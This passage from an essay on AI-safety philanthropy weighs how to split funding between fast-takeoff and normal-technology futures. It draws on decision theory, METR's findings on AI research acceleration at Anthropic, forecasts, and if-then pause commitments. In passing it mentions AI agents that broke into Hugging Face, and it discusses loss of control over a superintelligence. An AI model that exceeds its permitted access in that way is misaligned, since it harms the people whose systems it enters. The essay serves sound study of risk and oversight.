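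Buchak notes that a risk-avoidant donor usually has a reason to spread money among charities, but not when one charity insures against a danger that already exists. The cautious choice may then be to give that charity everything.

Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, rejects risk aversion in decisions that affect other people's welfare and recommends maximising their expected welfare. A funder that disagrees should at least apply its risk aversion to people's welfare rather than to its own record. A grant that achieves nothing embarrasses the foundation, but it leaves the people it was meant to protect no worse off than they would have been without it.

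### Diminishing returns

The calculations so far assume that the second million dollars does as much good as the first. But real programmes run short of good projects and qualified people, so returns diminish. Splitting the money can then be the best choice even for someone who cares only about expected value.

Let *s* be the share of a budget that goes to fast-world work, and 1 − *s* the share for normal-world work. For simplicity, leave out measures that help in both worlds. Suppose the benefit of each kind of work grows with the logarithm of the money spent on it, so that every doubling adds the same amount. If *p* is the chance of a fast world, and *V_F* and *V_N* are the stakes in the two worlds, the funder wants to make this sum as large as possible:

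*pV_F ln(s) + (1 − p)V_N ln(1 − s)*

Moving a little money to fast-world work brings a gain of *pV_F/s* for each unit moved, and costs *(1 − p)V_N/(1 − s)* in normal-world work. If the gain is larger than the cost, the funder should keep moving money. If it is smaller, the funder should move some back. The best split is where they are equal:

*pV_F/s = (1 − p)V_N/(1 − s)*

Solving for *s* gives:

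*s = pV_F / (pV_F + (1 − p)V_N)*

Each world's share of the budget is proportional to its probability multiplied by its stakes. If the fast world has a 5% chance and stakes of 100, and the normal world has a 95% chance and stakes of 20, the fast world's share is 5/(5 + 19), or about 21%.

| Chance of a fast world | Share of the budget for fast-world work |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 5% | 21% |
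| 10% | 36% |
| 25% | 63% |
| 50% | 83% |

These shares change gradually instead of switching at a threshold, as the choice between whole portfolios did. Two trustees who put the chance at 5% and 10% could agree on a share of about 28% without either finding it absurd.

This split depends partly on the logarithm, though, which makes the first dollar spent on anything extremely valuable and so guarantees some money to every world with a probability above zero. If benefits grow with the square root of spending instead, returns diminish more slowly, and the fast-world share drops to about 6% when the chance of a fast world is 5%. In *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder now called Coefficient Giving, guessed that, beyond tens of millions of dollars a year, giving ten times as much to a cause such as AI risk would accomplish only about twice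 as much. If that relation held at every level of spending, the fast-world share would be about 13%. Funders rarely argue about how quickly returns diminish, but moving from the logarithm to Karnofsky's guess has the same effect as lowering the chance of a fast world from 5% to about 3%.

### One donor and a whole field

The formula describes how to divide all the money in a field, and a single donor should not use it to divide their own donations. The economist Steven Landsburg argued in *Giving your all* (1997) that small donors who care only about the recipients should give everything to one cause. Suppose you decide to give your first donation to CARE, an aid charity, rather than the American Cancer Society. You wouldn't change your mind if you learned that a stranger had also given to CARE, because one donation barely reduces the need. Your own first donation barely reduces it either,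 so your second should also go to CARE.

*The one charity theorem* puts this mathematically. A small donation moves a cause only a short way along its curve of diminishing returns, and a short enough piece of any smooth curve is nearly straight, so the good done is very nearly the amount given multiplied by the slope. The donor therefore does the most good by giving everything to the cause with the steepest slope. Exact ties are very unlikely.

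Suppose other people already spend $10 million on fast-world work and $90 million on normal-world work. Suppose also that a fast world has a 5% chance of happening and that the stakes there are five times as high. The relative value of another dollar is then 5/10 for fast-world work and 19/90 for normal-world work, which is less than half as much. A donor with $100,000 should therefore give all of it to fast-world work, even though she thinks the normal world is nineteen times as likely. The two kinds of work become equally valuable at the margin when fast-world spending reaches about $23.7 million, so a donor would need more than about $13.7 million before it made sense to split. If fast-world work already had $30 million, the donor with $100,000 should give everything to normal-world work instead.

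This advice can fail if everyone follows it at once. Suppose a thousand donors each have $100,000 and read the same figures. If they all give everything to fast-world work to fill the gap, spending on it jumps to $110 million out of $200 million, when the formula calls for about $42 million. *Diversity In Giving* (2011) discusses a friend's suggestion that donors whose choices are correlated might diversify or add some randomness. Here, each donor could give 32% to fast-world work, or give everything to it with a 32% probability. It would be simpler to give at different times and check the totals first, using public lists of grants like Manifund's. Buchak adds that a risk-avoidant donor who expects everyone else to back one charity has a reason to back another, to hedge their collective bet.

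Large funders such as Coefficient Giving have a stronger reason to split their budgets because their grants are big enough to change the returns. Snowden finds that the most persuasive reasons for giving to several charities apply to large grant-makers and not to typical donors. Karnofsky did not think his own policy of diversifying made sense for someone giving $100, or even $100,000, a year.

The same reasoning applies to careers. A researcher can't usefully spend a fifth of her week on fast takeoff and the rest on hospital software, so she should look for the work where one more person with her training would help most. The field as a whole can still diversify if different researchers choose different work.

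### Work that others will do anyway

Some safety work will happen whether or not anyone donates to it. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has argued that the speed of takeoff determines how much. If takeoff is slow, AI will matter a great deal to the economy before it reaches human ability. Many alignment problems will then appear in ordinary products, and companies will pay people to fix them, so someone worried about existential risk should try to predict which problems industry will neglect. If takeoff is fast, the danger may never become much more obvious than it is today, and people motivated by existential risk will have to do most of the alignment research.

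He gives the example of using AI systems to help people judge the answers of other AI systems. He once thought only alignment researchers would have come up with such ideas. He came to think that companies would adopt simple versions anyway, and that alignment researchers contributed by finding where those versions would stop working.

The formula can include company spending. Suppose a funder has $100 million and companies will spend $60 million on the same normal-world problems regardless. If 21% of the combined $160 million should go to fast-world work, the funder must supply all of that, about $33 million, so its own fast-world share rises from 21% to 33%. If companies spent $380 million or more, the funder should put its entire budget into fast-world work even if the probability of a fast takeoff were only 5%.

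But company money replaces a donor's money only when it solves the same problem. A firm that sells diagnostic software wants it to give correct answers, but has much less interest in finding out how it affects nurses' work. There is a good case for leaving product reliability to industry, but a poor one for leaving it to deal with job losses, surveillance or the decline of the press, which are the harms Narayanan and Kapoor rank highest.

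Other researchers raised two further objections when Shlegeris made the argument. One was that companies fix the faults customers complain about, and may do so by training systems in ways that hide the remaining ones. Shlegeris replied that heavy public use makes many faults obvious, noting, for example, that people know social media feeds are built to attract clicks. The exchange suggests that even in a normal world, donors could sensibly target faults that users can't see. The other objection was that research takes time as well as people. If a problem needs fifteen years of sequential work, even a large number of engineers arriving in year ten can't finish it by year twelve.

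*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, 2035 and 2045. The scenarios differ in when takeoff begins, though later takeoffs would probably also be slower. In the later scenarios, governments and philanthropists have longer to notice the danger, so other people do more of the work. By the paper's two estimates, a future without an AI takeover is about 30% or 50% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, largely because extreme concentration of power is less likely. If the two dates are equally likely, concentrating on 2027 is therefore better only if it would reduce takeover risk by at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as many percentage points as concentrating on 2035.

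According to the note, experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once probably meet that condition, but funders probably don't, because large sums are hard to spend well in a hurry. It therefore suggests that the two groups focus on different worlds. The estimates are rough, and the note calls many of its inputs "illegible guesses", but the distinction between people and money doesn't depend on them. A fast-takeoff budget will be too large if it assumes that all the money can quickly produce trained researchers.

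### Worldview diversification

Coefficient Giving developed a policy for splitting money when it cannot settle which of several worldviews is right. Karnofsky called the policy worldview diversification. The funder puts substantial resources behind every worldview it finds highly plausible. A worldview here is a set of debatable beliefs, about facts, values or method, that favours one kind of giving. Karnofsky's clearest example compared malaria nets with campaigns to free hens from cages. The campaigns did about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the nets if a year of a hen's life counted for as much as a year of a human's, but no good if hens' suffering counted for nothing.

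His first argument uses diminishing returns. Suppose a funder has ten equal sums to divide among ten causes, each favoured by a different worldview. One sum does five units of good in the best cause and one unit in any of the others. Giving one sum to each cause does 9 + 5 = 14 units of good. If ten times the money does only twice the good, putting everything into the best cause does 10. The even spread does more good unless the best cause is at least nine times as good as each of the others.

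Karnofsky's second argument is about fairness between people with different values. Before knowing who will be rich, they might agree that anyone who ends up with vastly more money should support everyone's causes up to the point where returns fall sharply. By his rough figures, the rich person would lose half of what she could have achieved by her own values, and the others would gain far more. He also mentions practical benefits, such as having staff who know several fields and can expand work in one if the evidence changes.

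The first argument fits the two AI worldviews well if their expected values are similar. It does not help someone who puts the chance of a fast world at 0.1%. If the stakes are 100 in the fast world and 20 in the normal one, the normal world then has about 200 times the weight, and Karnofsky accepts that a gap of orders of magnitude probably outweighs diminishing returns. The fairness argument fits less well because the two camps disagree mainly about what AI will do, though they also differ over liberty and the proper limits of the state. A death from AI is as bad in one world as in the other, so a funder can compare the two worlds in the same units.

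The policy's weakest point is that someone has to decide what counts as one worldview. If a foundation divides its AI money equally between the normal-technology and fast-takeoff views, each gets half. If a staff member then proposes treating a ten-year takeoff as a separate worldview, each gets a third, although nobody has learned anything about AI. Karnofsky (2018), in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, proposed dividing capital into "buckets" whose size would reflect the funder's confidence in each worldview, the total value at stake, and fairness agreements between the worldviews. He never recommended equal shares. The first two factors are the probability and stakes in the formula above. Without weights, the budget depends on how someone listed the worldviews, but weighting the buckets properly brings back most of the expected-value calculation.

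### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method called robust decision making for problems where experts can't agree on probabilities. Analysts begin with the plans under discussion and the goals people care about. They use a computer model to test each plan in thousands of possible futures and look for the conditions that make it fail. Then they revise the plans and test them again. They want a plan that does reasonably well across a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

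*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early study by Robalino and Lempert, which asked whether governments should subsidise clean technology as well as tax carbon. The study compared taxes, subsidies and a combination of both, using 1,611 sets of assumptions to represent a far larger number of possible futures. It measured each policy's regret in the different scenarios. It then mapped which policy was better for different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy in which technologies became cheaper or better understood as more people adopted them. The combination was preferable to taxes alone when both probabilities were moderate or large. Officials could use that map without first agreeing on a forecast.

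*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* proposes using the same methods for AI policy, arguing that generating thousands of scenarios is more sensible than preparing in detail for the three most likely. RAND has moved in a similar direction. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that these methods could repair broken conversations between experts, decision-makers and the public in a fast-changing world. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, urge the United States to prioritize avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and to keep its options open, instead of trying to win a race or slow one down.

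The three portfolios illustrate such an analysis. If the chance of a fast world is between zero and 25%, B's expected value is at most 5 units below the best portfolio's, while N's can be 12.5 units below and F's 15. An analyst could reasonably call B robust, and trustees who can't agree on a probability might all accept it.

But this result depends on stopping the range at 25%. If the range runs to 50%, B can fall 20 units short while F's largest shortfall is still 15, so F becomes the robust choice. Leaving out probabilities above 25% is itself a judgement about how likely a fast world is. Mogensen and Thorstad raise this worry about the method in general, since a measure of how many plausible futures a plan succeeds in seems very similar to the probability that the analysts said they didn't have. They think there may be an answer. The worry is serious for AI because a modeller can make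 a plan look better or worse by generating more futures of one kind. In the climate study, each simulated future had to reproduce fifty years of data on growth and energy use, but nobody has data on an economy in which AI has taken over AI research.

Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why analysts should settle for a plan that is good enough when they could look for the best plan overall and take robustness into account. They find a possible defence in approval voting, an election system in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. If futures are treated as voters, a plan gets a vote from each future in which it does well enough, and the plan with the most votes wins. The result still depends on what the analysts count as good enough. Only portfolio B passes if the standard is averting at least 10 units in each world, but only F passes if the standard is coming within 20 units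 of the best result in each world.

A funder can get around part of this by asking for the map and ignoring the label "robust". In the invented example, the map plots the chance of a fast world against the harm that F would avert there. B has the highest expected value in a region that begins at a 10% chance, narrows as F becomes more effective, and disappears once F averts 140 units. Trustees who differ only about whether the chance is 11% or 15% don't need to resolve that disagreement, because B is best at both figures if F averts the original 100 units. But if one trustee thinks that research on supervising superintelligence would avert 40 units and another thinks 140, their disagreement determines where the money goes.

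## Can the decision wait until the evidence is clearer?

With a 5% chance of a fast world, the foundation that maximises expected value buys portfolio N and averts 19.25 units of harm on average. It could do better if it learned which world it was in before committing any money, because it would then buy F in a fast world and N in a normal one:

*0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 20 = 24*

The gain of 4.75 units is the value of information, meaning how much a decision improves, on average, if evidence arrives before anyone has to decide. The foundation should be willing to lose at most that much by waiting. Fraud and faulty diagnostic software go on harming people in the meantime, and if the delay destroyed a quarter of the good that N does in a normal world, it would cancel the whole gain.

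Evidence about AI is unlikely to be so clear. Suppose the foundation has an alarm that goes off in 80% of fast worlds and 10% of normal ones. If it goes off, the chance of a fast world rises from 5% to about 30%, and the foundation buys F, although a normal world is still more likely. If it stays silent, the chance falls to about 1%, and the foundation buys N. With this alarm, the foundation averts about 21.6 units on average, so the alarm is worth half as much as certainty. It would be worth less than 0.4 units if it went off in 30% of normal worlds instead of 10%, and nothing if it went off equally often in both kinds of world.

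### Warning time and response time

A warning is also worth less if it comes late. Suppose by the time the foundation learns which world it is in, F can avert only 30 units in a fast world, and B can do no better. The expected value of waiting is then 20.5, and the gain falls from 4.75 to 1.25. If late fast-world work averts only 5 units, which is no more than N would avert, the gain is zero.

To get the full benefit of waiting, a funder needs:

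*warning time > response time*

Warning time runs from when the evidence is clear enough to act on until a response would come too late to help. Response time is how long a response takes to start working, and it varies widely between measures. Coefficient Giving approved a $10 million grant within twelve days, but a new researcher needs years of training, and yearly audits in Illinois will start about a year and a half after the state's AI safety law was signed. If a takeoff gave one year's warning, funders could wait for the warning before making grants, but work on training researchers and setting up audits would have to start earlier.

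There may be much less warning than that. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, cautions that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

Funders can respond faster if they prepare. Suppose that without preparation a late warning leaves F averting only 5 units, but that spending a tenth of the budget now on training and planning raises this to 80. Even if the preparation is useless in a normal world, the foundation can put the other nine tenths into N and avert 18 units there. Its average is 0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 18 = 21.1 units, compared with 19.25 if it buys N and ignores the fast world. Preparing gives the higher average as long as the late response averts more than 43 units. So someone who thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely can spend nearly everything on the normal world and still have good reason to fund this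 preparation.

### Irreversible mistakes

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied a planner deciding whether to develop wild land. The planner can put off development but can't undo it. If the planner expects to learn more about what the land is worth, a positive average return isn't enough to justify developing it now, because doing so gives up the chance to use the new information. They called the value of that chance quasi-option value. It exists even for a planner who isn't averse to risk.

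Publishing a model's weights is a similar decision. Suppose, with made-up numbers again, that publication brings 10 units of benefit in a normal world and 100 units of harm in a fast one. At a 5% chance of a fast world, publishing now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 units, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if waiting a year would reveal which world it is and reduce the benefit by only 2 units, the developer could wait and publish only in a normal world, which is worth 0.95 × 8 = 7.6 units.

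Extinction is the clearest irreversible error in this debate. Losing control of a superintelligence would probably be another, as would letting a few people take sole control of one. Most mistaken grants are much easier to correct, because the foundation can spend next year's budget differently. Legislators can repeal a bad restriction, although companies that profit from it will lobby to keep it. An expiry date makes repeal unnecessary. Delay also does permanent harm when a patient dies while a restriction holds up a useful treatment. Those losses stop growing once the restriction ends, whereas extinction leaves nobody to correct the mistake.

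In Arrow and Fisher's argument, a planner delays an irreversible act. A funder who delays support for alignment research is putting off a reversible act, and may lose the chance to prevent an irreversible disaster, so people misuse the argument when they treat all waiting as caution. The argument also depends on learning something during the wait. If the evidence can't arrive before the harm does, waiting has only disadvantages.

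### Planning for what nobody can foresee

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a future in which AI is far more advanced than it is now, and they deliberately don't try to predict what follows. In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, they compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about how to prepare for an industrial world but would have wasted their time trying to predict electricity or computers. They expect people who live in the future they describe to be better placed to anticipate what comes next.

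This value-of-information argument is a good one if the next stage is far away and arrives slowly. The AI Futures Project tried to get dates from Narayanan and Kapoor but couldn't. It guesses from the analogy that they mean a gap of 50 to 100 years, and argues that even a crisis that distant deserves some basic precautions.

One of its examples, antibiotic resistance, shows that the disagreement depends on whether people can understand a problem early enough to prepare for it. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in 1945 that bacteria could become resistant if people took too little of it. Doctors understood the mechanism long before the crisis, so they could have prescribed more carefully without predicting the rest of modern medicine. In contrast, nobody in 1780 understood electricity well enough to prepare for power stations. Misaligned AI looks more like resistant bacteria,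 because researchers can already study weak examples of it, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Nobody can yet study how a superintelligence would behave, so planning how to supervise one is closer to preparing for power stations in 1780.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say they see no need to look further ahead because they reject fast takeoff. Someone who gives it a 5% chance doesn't share that premise and can't simply adopt the conclusion. A footnote to the joint statement in Asterisk quotes them as accepting that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI developers achieve recursive self-improvement. So a funder who follows them should give more weight to evidence about self-improvement than to any other kind.

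### How much faster is Anthropic improving its models?

The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, staffing and research efficiency, and they interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if it was really 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

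The public part of the case rests largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score for Anthropic's models has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's earlier figure was 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. Outsiders who see only released models would therefore notice the acceleration late or not at all.

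Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include models from other companies. METR also warned that the index measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

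METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone had raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. But this attribution is weaker than the finding that progress sped up. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, which it attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A new technique can speed up progress without starting a self-improving loop. In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress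 much.

Anthropic's employees gave far higher figures in informal polls, with some estimating that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. It had found that software developers' own estimates could be quite unreliable, and its experiments measured much smaller effects. In early 2025, developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the original group now took 18% less time with AI and that new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. The true gains may be larger, because the experiment missed some of the developers and tasks that benefit most.

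Even an accurate estimate of 12 would not make the whole company 12 times as fast. If AI speeds up a share *a* of the work by a factor *k* and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project speeds up by:

*1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)*

Speeding up 55% of the work twelvefold makes a project only about twice as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic recognised it in its own work when human code review became the bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such bottlenecks to keep appearing. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during its project.

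Anthropic published a chart in September showing that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, although Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. According to Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Benjamin Todd extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. But half a year of data can't show whether the trend will flatten, and humans supervised the work Claude led.

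### Could the loop sustain itself?

A doubling of the pace of progress could come from either an intelligence explosion or a one-off gain. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly AI improves at research and how quickly the remaining research gets harder.

Suppose the first advance takes 12 months, each advance makes AI researchers 50% more productive, and each takes 20% more work than the last. The second advance then takes 12 × 1.2 / 1.5 = 9.6 months and the third takes 7.7. If this continued, infinitely many advances would fit into five years. Physical limits would eventually stop it, but AI could become extremely capable first. If each advance instead takes 80% more work than the last, the second takes 14.4 months and the third 17.3, so progress slows down even if AI does all the research itself.

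Naam thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, and relies partly on OpenAI's records of its own research. OpenAI's models succeeded without human help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. At that rate, a model would finish about 5% of projects that consisted of twenty such tasks, if any failure ended the project. This calculation is too pessimistic because real agents can notice some of their mistakes and try again, but an autonomous researcher would also face tasks lasting weeks.

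Naam compares this record with the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability. OpenAI's models were 80% reliable on research tasks of about 15 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview was 80% reliable on METR's coding tests for tasks of about three hours, while AI 2027 had forecast about 11 hours by July 2026. Naam admits that these tasks are not directly comparable. Zvi considers Anthropic's pace of research several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline. Both comparisons can be accurate, because better assistants can double a company's pace of research long before they can work alone.

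The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a conclusion similar to Naam's by looking at costs. According to Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, they found that AI progress was accelerating, but that each unit of progress required more research spending. They also estimated an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, because their evidence comes from a period when people did most of the research.

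Smith also describes the opposing case from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI research resembles mathematics. AI became superhuman at mathematics quickly because computers could check its answers and it could practise thousands of times. Patel expects research to go the same way, and estimates that each automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work a week as a person. His argument is weakest for the creative work that, as Narayanan points out, computers can't check. A researcher can quickly measure whether a change made training cheaper, but may need years to learn whether a new research direction was worth pursuing. One of the most important open questions in the dispute is how much of AI research can be checked quickly.

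METR's November report weakens Naam's September claim that there was no sign yet of AI progress speeding up. Naam did not have the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models when he wrote that. The report doesn't affect his evidence about autonomy.

### Forecasts and slow adoption

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. The survey counted AI as AGI only if it outperformed a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Multiplying the experts' 80% by the 50% chance that a median date implies gives roughly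 a 40% chance by 2050.

These dates are much later than the AI 2027 team's, which range from 2030 to 2035 for a similar definition. The experts answered before METR's report, and the institute itself has suggested that the median expert is underestimating progress. More importantly for a budget, a date for AGI doesn't show how quickly takeoff would follow, since AI could reach that level in 2050 and go far beyond it within months.

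Companies have adopted AI slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on earnings remained at 37%. Narayanan expects a deeper reorganisation to follow. In his keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning, published on the website AI as Normal Technology in July, he gave the example that companies might one day write their own software instead of buying it.

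The AI Futures Project argues that people often adopt AI without waiting for their employers. It cites surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Those figures count anyone who uses the tools at all, so hospitals and law firms may still operate much as they did before.

### Which evidence separates the two views?

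Much of this evidence is less informative than it first appears, because both teams expected it.

| Evidence | Which view predicted it? | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|
| AI outscores experts on most benchmarks | Both | No |
| Companies adopt AI slowly | Both, until strong AGI | Hardly |
| Claude helps with most research tasks at Anthropic | Both | Hardly, while people still direct the work |
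| OpenAI's models often need help with short research tasks | Normal-technology view | Somewhat, though mainly against an early takeoff |
| Anthropic improves its models twice as fast as before | Fast-takeoff view | Somewhat, though a one-off gain would look the same |
| Each unit of progress costs more research spending | Normal-technology view | Somewhat, and more if it continues once AI does most of the research |

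In November 2025, the two teams agreed that AI might beat the best humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. They also agreed that early 2029 would probably look much like the present, with most people still employed, and that AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably. Neither team therefore expects daily life to change much before AI reaches that level on benchmarks, so people who wait for such a change before preparing for a fast takeoff could start too late.

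METR's result is the hardest to interpret. The joint statement predicted that research would speed up before strong AGI, "but not dramatically so", and people can disagree about whether a doubling is dramatic. If a sceptic who gives the fast world a 5% chance decides that METR's finding is twice as likely in a fast world as in a normal one, the sceptic's probability should rise to about 9.5%, which is just too low to justify switching from portfolio N to B. If the finding is four times as likely in a fast world, the probability rises to 17.4%, which is high enough to choose F. The same report can therefore justify either keeping the budget as it was or moving all of it, depending on a ratio nobody can measure precisely. This is another reason for a large funder to change its allocation gradually.

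The two teams recognised that they had little evidence to show which future was coming, and said they were working together on metrics that would show it. A year later, the argument over METR's report still relied on measures that others had designed. In March 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed a broader set of metrics. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, instead of staff. Others would track whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, and whether people's ability to oversee research keeps pace with it.

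The most useful measurement would compare the speed of progress with how much people direct the work. On the normal-technology view, progress should slow when people withdraw, because the tasks they still do are the ones AI can't, while on the fast-takeoff view it should speed up. But a company may have little warning time left by the time it can make that comparison for a whole research programme. Smaller trials could give an earlier answer. A company could hand one research area to AI for three months, on models too weak to be dangerous, and publish how much progress it made. CSET notes that the public evidence now depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies, so a law may have to require them to publish such results.

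### Acting on a trigger

Policymakers can postpone an expensive measure by agreeing in advance on what would trigger it, which is called an if-then commitment. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can do most AI research alone, the company will stop training stronger models until outside experts approve its safeguards. People who disagree about whether the condition will ever be met can still agree on what to do if it is. In a normal-technology world, a well-chosen commitment should impose almost no burden.

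Anthropic's experience shows how such a promise can fail. In 2023 it pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is understandable, because a pause by one company may give the lead to a less careful rival, but Anthropic already had rivals in 2023. The promise was easy to make while the condition for pausing was distant, and it became harder to keep as that condition approached, which is when it has to hold.

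Anthropic has voluntarily paused some work since dropping the pledge, but outsiders can no longer predict when it will pause. In June the company called for a verifiable worldwide mechanism to slow or pause frontier development, which would deal with the problem of rivals if governments could agree on one.

Someone trustworthy also has to decide whether a trigger's condition has been met. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and found that it did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because its staff survey had too small a sample and its questions were too coarse. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed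 the company's early warning threshold.

That threshold involved a doubling of the pace of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the later assessment that the company appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy.

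Nobody can measure the pace of research accurately enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so a credible trigger must include a rule, set in advance, for handling uncertain estimates. With METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, a rule that requires action when the upper end passes 2 would already have triggered a response, but one based on the lower end would not. The first rule will raise more false alarms but miss fewer real dangers. Governments could use both, requiring light measures such as monthly reports and access for outside evaluators once the upper end passes 2, and a halt in training only once the lower end does.

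Companies also have good reasons to hide the evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the company's redactions by arguing that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other developers go faster. He promised another report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its scaling policy. His worry is reasonable, but a trigger can work without the company publishing trade secrets if an independent evaluator sees the evidence and has the right to announce whether the company has crossed the threshold. METR could publish its main conclusions in this case, but it took part by invitation. An evaluator whose verdict triggers a burdensome response will need a right of access that the company can't withdraw.

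A foundation can commit itself much more easily, since no rival gains when it moves a grant. Its trustees' preferred portfolio changes when their estimate of the probability of a fast world rises above 10%, and again above 16.7%. They could write down now which findings would raise the estimate past each point, which would make it harder to explain away an unwelcome result later. But the commitment is only useful if the people and organisations they would want to fund exist by then, so the foundation has to start funding some of them before those findings arrive.
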